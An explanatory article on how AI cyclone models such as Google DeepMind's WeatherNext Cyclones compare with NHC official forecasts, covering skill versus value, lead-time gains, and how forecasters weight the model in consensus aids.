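# AI tropical cyclone forecasts: from forecast skill to warning time, decisions and avoided losses

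## Cyclone forecasts, warnings, and the difference between skill and value

A tropical cyclone is a rotating storm that draws its energy from warm ocean water. Once its sustained winds reach 64 knots (kt), or 74 miles an hour, it is a hurricane in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific and a typhoon in the western North Pacific. Its wind, rain and storm surge, the seawater that the wind pushes ashore, all cause harm. Cyclones often take days to reach land, so people in the way can shutter buildings, move ships or leave if they learn early enough where the storm is going.

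For decades forecasters have relied mainly on computer models that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, along with statistical models based on past storms. AI models instead learn patterns from records of past weather. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which forecasts cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, began using AI models in its real-time work in 2025. That season one of them, from Google DeepMind, was slightly more accurate than the NHC's own Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead, according to the NHC's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The value of such a gain depends on what happens after the model has run.

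### What a forecast contains and when it comes out

A National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast covers a storm's track, intensity and size. The track is the path that forecasters expect the storm's centre to follow. Intensity is the maximum sustained wind near the surface, averaged over one minute. For size, forecasters estimate how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 kt extend from the centre in each of four quadrants. According to *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*, the NHC gives these figures for 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead, but it forecasts the radius of hurricane-force (64 kt) wind only to 72 hours.

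Most people see the forecast as a cone on a map. The NHC draws the cone from circles along the forecast track, sizing each circle so that two-thirds of its track errors over the previous five years would fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 62 nautical miles (n mi) at 48 hours and 200 n mi at 120 hours; a nautical mile is 1.85 km. The cone shows only where the centre of the storm is likely to go, and flooding and tornadoes often occur well outside it.

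A new forecast cycle begins every six hours, at 0000, 0600, 1200 and 1800 UTC, and the NHC releases the forecast three hours later. Lead time is measured from the start of the cycle to the moment being forecast, so a "48-hour" forecast describes conditions 45 hours after its release. The timetable also limits which model runs a forecaster can use. The 1200 run of the Global Forecast System, the US National Weather Service's global model, finishes at about 1600, an hour after the 1200 forecast is released. The forecaster therefore uses the 0600 run, adjusted to match the storm's observed position and strength at 1200.

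A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible along a particular stretch of coast, and a hurricane warning means that forecasters expect them there. The NHC issues the watch about 48 hours, and the warning about 36 hours, before it expects tropical-storm-force winds (34 kt, or 39 miles an hour) to arrive. The National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks* explains that the NHC times them by these weaker winds because preparing may already be unsafe once they begin. Storm surge watches and warnings follow the same 48- and 36-hour intervals. While any coastal watch or warning is in force, the NHC issues public advisories every three hours, and it can issue a special advisory at any time if the storm changes significantly.

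Warning lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of dangerous conditions. It does not automatically grow when forecasts improve. The National Hurricane Center's (NHC's) *New Definitions of Tropical Storm and Hurricane Watches and Warnings for 2010* set the current lead times. The NHC's Atlantic track errors at 24 to 72 hours have fallen by about 75% over roughly the past two decades, but the standard hurricane warning still comes 36 hours ahead. Smaller errors can help in other ways, for instance by placing the warning on the right stretch of coast.

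### Error and skill

At the end of each season, the NHC compares its forecasts with the "best track", its reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. Track error is the great-circle distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots.

Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the raw error says little about how well the forecaster did. Skill adjusts for this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline:

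skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A perfect forecast has 100% skill, one as accurate as the baseline has zero, and a worse one has negative skill. For track, the NHC's baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses climatology (how earlier storms moved) and persistence (how this storm is moving now), but no information about the current surrounding atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the NHC verified 148 track forecasts at 48 hours. Their mean error was 53.4 n mi, against 190.6 n mi for CLIPER5, so their skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 72.0%.

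Error and skill can tell different stories about the same season, as the 48-hour Atlantic figures from Cangialosi and colleagues show.

| 48-hour official forecast | Mean error | Baseline error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 2020–24 | 58.7 n mi | 203.1 n mi | 71.1% |
| Track, 2025 | 53.4 n mi | 190.6 n mi | 72.0% |
| Intensity, 2020–24 | 10.0 kt | 16.5 kt | 39.4% |
| Intensity, 2025 | 13.7 kt | 23.1 kt | 40.7% |

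Track error in 2025 was 9% below the average of the previous five years, but the baseline error was also 6% lower because the storms were easier to forecast. If skill had stayed at its earlier level, the easier storms alone would have lowered the mean error to about 55 n mi, roughly two-thirds of the improvement. Many storms also strengthened very fast that year, and the official intensity error rose by 37%, to 13.7 kt. Intensity skill still increased slightly because the baseline error rose even more. Comparing errors with a baseline is a fair way to judge forecasters, but a town preparing for a hurricane has to cope with the full error.

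The adjustment is also rough. In an unpublished NHC study of 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5 errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baseline suitable for whole seasons and probably less useful for a single storm.

Average errors can also hide differences that matter to users. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) imagine two temperature forecasters who each make ten forecasts. One is wrong by 1°F every time, while the other is exactly right nine times and wrong by 10°F once. Both have a mean absolute error of 1°F, but Brooks and Doswell think most users would get more value from the first. Cyclone forecast errors are uneven too. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center's track errors were generally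 low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa and much larger for Imelda and Fernand. The center's *Forecast Verification* pages list the individual errors of Atlantic forecasts back to 1970.

### Quality and value

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and what then happened; error and skill both measure aspects of it. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people gain by making decisions with the forecast. (NHC verifiers use "consistency" in another sense, for how little a forecast changes from one cycle to the next.)

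Forecast quality can be calculated from a record of forecasts and a record of outcomes, even for a storm that nobody was watching. But even a perfect forecast has value, in Murphy's sense, only if someone with something at stake can act on it and has enough time to do so. *Forecast verification*, a reference site on methods from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), gives the example of forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which are almost always right but useful to hardly anyone. The site also describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each one in the wrong spot. Its forecast would do poorly on most standard scores, though a forecaster writing the public forecast might find it very useful.

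A warning's value also depends on whether it leaves the user enough time to act. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, describe a farmer whose crops lie in the path of a hailstorm. Severe thunderstorm warnings then generally gave less than an hour's notice, and a farmer could do little in that time to save the crop. The farmer's main decision was whether to buy hail insurance. That depended on how often hail falls in the area, so a more accurate warning would not change it. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) turns the same idea into a practical test for farm forecasts, proposing that forecasters should be able to name at least one high-value decision that their forecast could change at the lead time they have tested.

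Forecast quality and value therefore need not rise together. Murphy described the relationship as inherently nonlinear and warned that value may fall as quality rises if quality is measured too narrowly. Doswell and Brooks show how this can happen when an agency judges itself by the share of events it predicted. The agency can improve that score simply by predicting the event more often, but a user who pays for every false alarm ends up worse off. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) notes that a large gain in quality may add no value, while a small one may bring a notable benefit.

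The simplest case of a forecast gaining skill without gaining value on land is a storm that stays at sea. A hypothetical hurricane turns north 600 n mi off the US coast, with tropical-storm-force winds reaching 150 n mi from its centre. Better guidance cuts the 48-hour track error from 60 to 30 n mi, which raises skill from 68% to 84% if the baseline error is 190 n mi. Under either forecast, the dangerous wind stays hundreds of miles offshore, the NHC issues no coastal watch, and nobody on land does anything differently, though a ship's captain nearby might gain from the better forecast.

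The NHC's seasonal averages give a forecast for a hurricane about to come ashore the same weight as any other. From 2021 to 2025, Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate at every lead time when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect, so the averages understated the accuracy of the track forecasts that matter most to the United States. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy to extra observations, including those from aircraft that fly into the storm.

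### From guidance to avoided loss

Between a better model and a saved house or life lies a series of steps:

guidance → official forecast → warning → decision → protective action → avoided loss

Guidance is the model output that forecasters consult. It affects the official forecast only if it arrives in time and the forecaster gives it weight. A change in the official forecast affects the warning only if it is large enough to alter which coast is at risk, how severe the danger is or when it begins. A 10 nautical mile shift in the track may not change any warning.

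After that, decisions pass to people outside the forecasting agency, including households, hospitals, port operators and the emergency managers who order evacuations. Stewart, Pielke and Nath, who studied the use of forecasts in snow removal, argue that better science benefits users only if someone turns it into products that fit their needs, the information reaches them in time and in a usable form, and they make better choices because of it. Much research on forecast value assumes that the last condition is met. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), for example, evaluates forecasts on the assumption that users decide optimally. Such work can show what a forecast makes possible, but researchers have to observe users to find out what they do with it.

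A good decision can still fail to prevent losses if the road out is jammed or the family has no car. Users must also weigh the cost of protective action against the loss they hope to prevent.

Avoided loss is the hardest step to measure because the loss did not happen. Doswell and Brooks point out that most users save money with forecasts rather than earn it, and that documenting a saving requires knowing what the costs and losses would have been otherwise. For an AI model, the baseline is usually the forecast that the NHC would have issued from its existing guidance, rather than no forecast. In the five seasons before AI models entered its operations, NHC forecasts already had 71% skill at 48 hours.

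## How much accuracy AI models have added, and what an extra day means

In August 2026 *Nature* published an evaluation of WeatherNext Cyclones, the AI model that was slightly more accurate than the NHC's Atlantic track forecasts in 2025. The developers' announcement, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), described the gain as "an extra day's worth of predictive accuracy", meaning that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The gain depends heavily on which forecast the model is compared with. For three-day forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season, it was about 34 hours over the main US global model and about nine hours over the NHC's official forecast.

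*WeatherNext Cyclones*, a Hugging Face download page for developers, identifies the model as FNV3, its public label during the 2025 season. GDMI is the NHC's adjusted version of the model's ensemble mean.

### How WeatherNext Cyclones works

Forecasters have traditionally used different models for track and intensity. Global models capture the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone, but most have grids too coarse to represent the violent winds around its core. Regional hurricane models cover a smaller area in finer detail and forecast intensity better. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts both track and intensity with one neural network, on a global grid with points about 28 km apart.

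Most of its training data describe global weather. They include ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the centre's more recent operational analyses, its best estimates of the atmosphere at a given moment. The rest come from IBTrACS, an international archive of the position, maximum wind, central pressure and size of nearly 5,000 past storms.

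The network works with maps, so the developers converted the storm records, which are short lists of numbers, into maps. One map gives the probability that a cyclone exists at each point, with a smooth bump around the storm's centre, as a referee explains in the journal's *Peer Review File*. Other maps hold the storm's properties, such as its maximum wind.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, sets out how the model makes a forecast:

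1. The network takes in two global weather maps, one for the starting time and one for six hours earlier, plus a list of 32 random numbers.
2. In a single pass it calculates the weather six hours ahead, along with the cyclone maps for that time.
3. A tracking program finds the storm's centre on the probability map and reads its intensity and size from the other maps at that point.
4. The new weather map becomes an input and the network runs again. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast.

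The random numbers feed into layers throughout the network and slightly alter its calculations, so each new set of numbers gives a different forecast from the same starting weather. These forecasts make up the ensemble.

Training has to make those differences realistic. The network produced two forecasts for each training case, and the developers scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which for two forecasts is their average error minus half the difference between them. Lower scores are better. If the observed wind was 100 kt, two forecasts of 90 kt would score 10 − 0 = 10, while forecasts of 90 and 110 kt would score 10 − 10 = 0. The score therefore penalises forecasts that agree with each other and are wrong. Over many cases, a model gets the best average score only if the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

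The developers also trained four versions of the network separately, and each supplies 12 or 13 forecasts to the standard 50-member ensemble. Google DeepMind expanded the ensemble to 1,000 members for the 2026 season to capture rare but dangerous outcomes. If the members were independent draws from the true range of possibilities, a 50-member ensemble would miss an outcome with a 1% chance about 60% of the time. In a 1,000-member ensemble, about ten members would show it.

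### Why intensity was harder for AI

Earlier AI weather models forecast cyclone tracks well but intensity poorly. They were trained on global analyses, whose grids smooth out a cyclone's strongest winds, so the storms they forecast were too weak. ECMWF's AI model still had this problem in 2025. Its track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were lower than those of the NHC's official forecast, but it had almost no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). ECMWF has since developed a correction that removes much of the error, but its *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the forecast peaks of some fast-strengthening storms are still too low.

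Alet and colleagues ran two experiments to find out where their model's improvement came from. In the first, they added the storm records to the training data but still located and measured storms on the ordinary weather maps. Track forecasts improved slightly at lead times of five to seven days, and intensity forecasts hardly changed. In the second, they read the storm's position and strength from the learned cyclone maps, and intensity forecasts improved consistently. The network thus seems to have learned how strong a storm usually is in given surrounding weather, without simulating the storm's core in detail. A referee made the related point in the *Peer Review File* that the predicted cyclone properties never feed back into the model's weather forecast.

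### The 2023–24 tests

The *Nature* evaluation covers cyclones from 2023 and 2024. For each test year, the developers retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, so its training data did not include the storms it was forecasting. The main baselines were ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (ENS); HAFS, a current US regional hurricane model; and GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind AI model.

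Alet and colleagues compared track forecasts from the WeatherNext ensemble and ENS for storms worldwide, using each ensemble's average position. WeatherNext's mean error reached 300 km at a lead time 27 hours longer than that of ENS. The developers claim this as a decade's progress because ENS gained about 22 hours on the same measure between 2005–14 and 2015–24. The NHC's mean five-day error in the 2025 Atlantic season was also 300 km (162 n mi), so the 27-hour gain applies to forecasts several days ahead.

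For intensity, the baseline was HWRF, a US hurricane model that has a long record but that newer models have superseded. In the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, WeatherNext's mean error reached 15 kt at a lead time 40 hours longer than HWRF's. HWRF had gained about 31 hours of lead time in the preceding decade.

The track comparison is fairer than the one with HWRF because it compares two ensemble means. HWRF produces a single forecast, whereas averaging many forecasts cancels some of their random errors. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee called it unfair to compare an ensemble mean with a single forecast. The developers replied that forecasters routinely use both and that the NHC verifies them together. That is a good defence of the comparison as a guide to what forecasters should use, but it doesn't show how much of the 40 hours comes from AI and how much from averaging.

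Another referee objected that most of the comparisons include a forecast only if every model predicted that the storm would still exist. The referee warned that this favours models that may miss many storms but do well on the few they predict, and asked for each model's hit rate.

The timing assumptions, however, favoured the European ensemble (ENS). ENS usually reaches forecasters too late for the next forecast cycle, so they work from a run that is 12 hours old. In the comparisons that allow for delays, Alet and colleagues treated the ENS run as six hours old, the same as WeatherNext. The 27-hour figure does not account for delays.

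Few independent checks of these results exist. NHC and UK Met Office staff co-wrote the paper, as did several of the people who have since published verification figures. One independent check comes from the referee who raised the problem of cautious models and had separately evaluated the model's live forecasts for other research. The referee found that the model gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification than existing models did.

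### How to measure a gain in hours

On a graph of forecast error against lead time, each model has a curve that generally rises to the right. The vertical distance between two curves shows how much smaller one model's error is at a given lead time. The horizontal distance is the lead-time gain:

gain = T − T′

Here T is the lead time of the new forecast, and T′ is the lead time at which the baseline has the same error.

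The calculation is easy to repeat with the track errors that Cangialosi and colleagues published for the 2025 Atlantic season. GDMI's mean error at 72 hours was 66.5 n mi. The US global model (GFSI) had an error of 64.3 n mi at 36 hours and 78.9 n mi at 48 hours. If its error grew steadily in between, it reached 66.5 n mi at

T′ = 36 + 12 × (66.5 − 64.3) / (78.9 − 64.3) ≈ 38 hours

The gain is therefore 72 − 38 = 34 hours. The same method gives these results for other baselines and for the eastern North Pacific, where GDMI's 72-hour error was 45.3 n mi:

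| Baseline | Atlantic: same error at | Atlantic gain | Eastern North Pacific: same error at | Eastern North Pacific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US global model (GFSI) | 38 h | 34 h | 40 h | 32 h |
| European global model (EMXI) | 49 h | 23 h | 34 h | 38 h |
| Simple consensus (TVCA or TVCE) | 53 h | 19 h | 48 h | 24 h |
| NHC official forecast (OFCL) | 63 h | 9 h | 57 h | 15 h |

"An extra day" fairly describes the Atlantic gain over the European model and is nearly right for the gain over the simple consensus, which averages several models. It greatly overstates the gain over the official forecast, which is the forecast most people receive. Measured against CLIPER5, the no-skill baseline, the Atlantic gain would be 54 hours.

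Averaging accounts for part of the gain here too, since GDMI is an ensemble mean while GFSI and EMXI are single forecasts. In the Atlantic, the mean of the US global ensemble (AEMI) had the same error at about 46 hours as GDMI had at 72 hours. Compared with AEMI, the gain falls from 34 hours to about 26.

A lead-time gain also depends on how fast the baseline's error grows. Between 60 and 72 hours, the official Atlantic track error grew by 1.6 n mi an hour. GDMI's error at 72 hours was 14.9 n mi smaller, and dividing that by 1.6 gives the nine-hour gain. When errors grow slowly, a small improvement in accuracy adds many hours of lead time. From 2020 to 2024, for example, the NHC's mean Atlantic intensity error was 10.0 kt at 48 hours and 10.9 kt at 72 hours, so a model that cut the 72-hour error by 0.9 kt would have gained a full day.

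This affects how to interpret the 40-hour intensity gain in the *Nature* evaluation. At the same 15 kt threshold in the 2025 Atlantic data, GDMI gained about 45 hours over HWRF and 31 hours over HWRF's successor, HAFS. It gained no time over the official forecast, because both reached 15 kt at about 76 hours.

A full day's gain in accuracy lets people trust the NHC's existing five-day forecasts further ahead, but it does not mean that they hear about a storm a day sooner. Suppose a port manager will act only when the average track error is 66.5 n mi or less. In 2025, a manager using GDMI could have acted 34 hours earlier than one using the US global model, but only nine hours earlier than one using the official forecast.

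### The 2025 season

GDMI's advantage over the official forecast varied with lead time and ocean basin. The table gives mean track errors in nautical miles from Cangialosi and colleagues, who compared the two on the same set of forecasts.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: GDMI | Atlantic: number of forecasts | Eastern North Pacific: official | Eastern North Pacific: GDMI | Eastern North Pacific: number of forecasts |
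|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 48 h | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 h | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 h | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 h | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI did best at the shorter lead times. Its error was 18% lower than that of the official forecasts at 72 hours, only slightly lower at 96 hours, and 3% higher at 120 hours. In the eastern North Pacific, its error was no lower than the official one at 24 hours, but it was 27% lower at 96 hours and 22% lower at 120 hours. The official forecasts for that basin were themselves the most accurate on record at lead times from 24 to 120 hours.

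In its summary, the NHC says that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic track forecasts. It was comparing skill, which at 72 hours was 77% for GDMI and 72% for the official forecast. That five-point difference in skill corresponds to an 18% smaller error.

GDMI did not improve on the official intensity forecast overall. In the Atlantic, both had a mean error of 14.6 kt at 72 hours. GDMI was better by less than 1 kt between 36 and 60 hours, and worse at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours. In the eastern North Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. For most of the season, forecasters saw an earlier version of GDMI. On 25 September, Google DeepMind upgraded the program that extracts storm data from the model's maps. Alet and colleagues found that this improved intensity noticeably and storm size by a very large amount.

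These comparisons have an important weakness because NHC forecasters could see GDMI's forecasts when they wrote the official one. The National Weather Service describes 2025 as a year of experimentation in which forecasters began using AI models as guidance once they had experience with them. If GDMI improved the official forecast, the nine-hour gap understates its contribution. Measuring that contribution would require knowing what the forecasters would have written without GDMI.

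For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, the average five-day official track error was about half the 2020–24 average, according to NOAA, the NHC's parent agency. GDMI was the best individual model, and as good as the official forecast or slightly better. These scores don't show whether forecasters relied heavily on GDMI that season or reached much the same view from other evidence.

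The NHC moves its forecast track gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to plan around (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). Part of GDMI's lead may reflect that choice. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, GDMI had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its early forecasts also jumped around far more.

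The small number of long-range forecasts is another reason for caution. The Atlantic comparison at 120 hours uses 59 forecasts, and these are far from independent. With forecasts six hours apart, a ten-day storm yields about 20 five-day forecasts, many of which share the same error in the steering winds, so three such storms could supply the whole sample. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern North Pacific, because GDMI was unavailable early in the season.

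GDMI's 4.6 n mi deficit at 120 hours is therefore weak evidence that the official forecast is better at that range. The same small sample also offers little support for an extra day of lead time. At an error of 300 km, the threshold in the *Nature* evaluation, GDMI gained only about two hours over the European global model in the 2025 Atlantic season. The 27-hour figure is the better guide to average performance because it comes from two years of storms around the world, though it uses a different European baseline. The Atlantic result shows how far a single season in one basin can depart from that average.

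### The 2026 season

Preliminary figures for 2026 show a similar result for track forecasts. In Lowry's comparisons up to 6 September, which combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, GDMI had lower track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equal on intensity, where HCCA, a consensus that weights its component models by past performance and corrects for their biases, performed best. Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that GDMI was still ahead of the official track forecast in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in mid-October.

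James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, compiled both sets of figures. The NHC will probably not publish its own verification until spring 2027, since its report on 2025 came out on 30 March 2026.

The combined average probably reflects the Pacific more than the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which became a hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. GDMI had already shown a large gain at five days in the eastern North Pacific in 2025, but whether it can do the same in the Atlantic is still unclear.

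AI models did strikingly well on the one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, which came ashore at Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Lowry reported a comparison of ensemble forecasts of the storm by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's models predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and were the closest on location. The European and US physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. AI ensembles from the ECMWF and the US weather service predicted the track less accurately than DeepMind's models, but much more accurately than their physics-based counterparts.

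HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is another co-author of the *Nature* paper. Isaias is also a single storm, and the physics-based ensembles did unusually badly on it, with track errors more than twice the five-year average. For people on that stretch of coast, though, the difference was larger than any seasonal average suggests. Anyone planning around the physics-based ensembles alone would have expected at least a day more to prepare than they had.

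## How forecasters combine a consensus with individual models

The NHC publishes one track and one maximum wind speed for each lead time, however much the models disagree. Its forecasters usually start from a consensus, an average of several models, and then decide how far to move towards any model they trust more. An accurate new model can therefore improve the official forecast through the consensus formula and through the forecaster's judgement. In 2025 WeatherNext Cyclones could influence the forecast only through that judgement. For 2026 the NHC added it to three consensus formulas, but it has only a one-sixth weight in the one for track.

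### The forecast cycle

In the 1200 UTC cycle, the forecaster has three hours to establish the storm's position and strength, compare the guidance and write the forecast. A model is "early" if its output for that cycle arrives before the forecast is released at 1500 UTC, and "late" if it arrives afterwards. Simple statistical models can run in seconds, so they are early. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that models that simulate the atmosphere in many layers are nearly always late.

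To use a late model, the NHC shifts the model's previous run. Suppose the 0600 run placed the storm's centre 15 n mi too far south at 1200. A program smooths the forecast track and moves it 15 n mi north, so that it passes through the observed position, and adjusts the intensity similarly. Hour 78 of the old run then serves as the 72-hour forecast for the new cycle. The NHC calls the result an interpolated model and usually marks it with a final "I", so GDMN, the raw mean of the Google DeepMind ensemble, becomes GDMI.

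The program accepts runs up to 12 hours old, which matters for the European, British and Canadian global models because they run every 12 hours, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. Shifting an older run corrects the storm's starting point, but the run still lacks six or 12 hours of newer observations of the surrounding atmosphere.

An AI model can produce a forecast in minutes, but WeatherNext Cyclones also reaches forecasters late because it has to wait for ECMWF's analysis of the current weather, which it uses as its starting point. Alet and colleagues apply the same kind of shift, which they call "earlification", to their model's runs in many of their main comparisons.

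### Simple and corrected consensus

A simple consensus gives every member equal weight. For track, the NHC uses one called TVCN, which appears in its tables as TVCA in the Atlantic and TVCE in the eastern North Pacific. IVCN is the intensity equivalent. Forecasters still get an average when some models are missing, as long as at least two members are available.

A corrected consensus adjusts its members and weights them by past performance. In simplified form:

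forecast = w₁(f₁ − b₁) + w₂(f₂ − b₂) + …

Here f is a model's forecast, b is its usual bias and w is its weight. If a model tends to place storms 20 n mi too far west, the formula moves its forecast 20 n mi east before averaging. A simple consensus doesn't correct for bias, so if all its members tend to place storms 20 n mi too far west, their average does too. The NHC's main corrected aids are HCCA, from the US Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, and FSSE, the Florida State Super Ensemble.

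The 2025 track errors, in nautical miles, show both the promise and the risk of correction.

| Consensus aid | Basin | 48 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (TVCA) | Atlantic | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| Corrected (HCCA) | Atlantic | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| Corrected (FSSE) | Atlantic | 58.5 | 95.7 | 229.3 |
| Simple (TVCE) | Eastern North Pacific | 45.0 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| Corrected (HCCA) | Eastern North Pacific | 43.2 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
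| Corrected (FSSE) | Eastern North Pacific | 41.0 | 56.7 | 128.6 |

HCCA beat the simple consensus in every column. FSSE beat it at two and three days, but at five days in the Atlantic its error was 21% larger than the simple consensus's. Over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, the simple consensus was slightly better than the other two at longer lead times in the Atlantic.

Corrections based on past bias fail when the bias changes. From 2020 to 2024, the NHC's five-day Atlantic forecasts had an average bias of only 11 n mi. In 2025 they fell, on average, 120 n mi to the east-northeast of the storm's true position, so a correction based on the earlier seasons would have removed very little of the error. The most accurate five-day Atlantic model also often changed from one season to the next between 2001 and 2025, according to Cangialosi's NHC training slides, *What the Models Do and What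 they Don't Do*.

### Why averaging works

If one model puts the storm too far left and another too far right, their average is closer to the truth than either. How much a consensus gains depends on how often its members' errors differ in this way. Suppose that n models have no bias, that each has an error spread (standard deviation) of σ, and that the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The error spread of their average is then

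σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If five models each have an error spread of 100 n mi, their consensus has a spread of 45 n mi when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 100 n mi when they always make the same error (ρ = 1). With ρ = 0.5, the spread is 77 n mi. Adding more models of the same kind then helps little, because even an unlimited number would reduce the spread only to 71 n mi.

Now add a better model, with a spread of 75 n mi and the same correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. An equal-weighted average of all six has a spread of 73 n mi, hardly better than the new model alone. The best weight for the newcomer is

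w = (C − K) / (C + N − 2K)

where C is the error variance of the old consensus (6,000), N is that of the newcomer (75² = 5,625) and K is the covariance between them (0.5 × 100 × 75 = 3,750). This gives w = 2,250 / 4,125, or about 55%, and the spread falls to 69 n mi. With equal weights, the newcomer counts for only 17%, and the consensus gets about half of the improvement it could have had.

The new model's value also depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the older models. In this table, the older models' errors still have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and only the new model's correlation with them changes.

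| Newcomer's correlation with each older model | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70 n mi | 63 n mi |
| 0.50 | 73 n mi | 69 n mi |
| 0.65 | 75 n mi | 73 n mi |

At a correlation of 0.65, an equal-weighted consensus is no better than the newcomer by itself.

Forecasters have some reason to expect the errors of AI and physics-based models to be less correlated. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that the two kinds of model make different types of errors because they use different methods, and described AI models as new, independent guidance. AI models are only partly independent, though. WeatherNext Cyclones takes its starting conditions from the centre that runs the European global model, so an error in analysing a steering wind could affect both forecasts.

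AI models have even more in common with one another. The NHC lists seven, all trained at least partly on the ERA5 weather record. If two AI models each have an error spread of 75 n mi, averaging their forecasts reduces it to 65 n mi when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. When ρ is 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 73 n mi. Seven AI models in close agreement may therefore provide much less evidence than seven independent forecasts would.

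### What WeatherNext Cyclones adds to the consensus

In April 2026 the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) at Colorado State University announced that it was working with the NHC to rebuild the simple consensus aids and HCCA to include the Google DeepMind model (CIRA, *New Publication*, 2026). By 1 June the NHC had added GDMI to the simple consensus aids for track, intensity (IVCN) and wind radii (RVCN), but HCCA's listed inputs were still 11 physics-based and statistical models.

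The track consensus now has six members: the US global ensemble mean, the European and UK global models, two regional hurricane models, and GDMI. The intensity consensus, IVCN, has eight. GDMI therefore has a weight of about 17% for track and 12.5% for intensity when every member is available.

The *Nature* evaluation reported that WeatherNext Cyclones improved an operational consensus, and a referee listed this among its main results. The NHC's 2025 errors give a rough idea of how large the benefit could be. The average of two forecast positions can never be farther from the truth than the average of their two errors. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, TVCA had a mean error of 98.8 n mi and GDMI one of 66.5 n mi. If the NHC had given GDMI a one-sixth share and left the rest of the consensus alone, the error would have been at most

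(5/6 × 98.8) + (1/6 × 66.5) = 93.4 n mi

That is a reduction of at least 5%, and more if some of the errors cancelled. At 120 hours, GDMI's advantage over the simple consensus was smaller, so the minimum reduction is about 1.5%.

A larger share for GDMI would have helped more at 72 hours. In theory, the old consensus should get some weight only if the correlation between its errors and GDMI's is lower than GDMI's error spread divided by the consensus's. With mean errors as a stand-in for spreads, that ratio was 66.5 / 98.8, or 0.67. If the correlation was higher than 0.67, GDMI alone would have been best in hindsight. But forecasters could not know that in advance, and the comparison covers only one season. At 120 hours the ratio was 0.91, so the case for keeping the other models was much stronger.

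The 2025 errors also hint at how much GDMI influenced forecasters before the consensus formulas included it. Over 2023–25 as a whole, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as TVCA, HCCA and FSSE. In 2025 they were better than all three at 72 hours, with a mean error of 81.4 n mi. That error was 29% of the way from HCCA's error to GDMI's, and 54% of the way from TVCA's to GDMI's. In the eastern North Pacific, the figures were 39% and 62%.

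If forecasters would otherwise have done about as well as a consensus, these figures suggest that roughly a third to three-fifths of GDMI's advantage reached the official three-day forecast. This estimate is rough because forecasters can also beat a consensus for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Envelope, ensemble spread and cone

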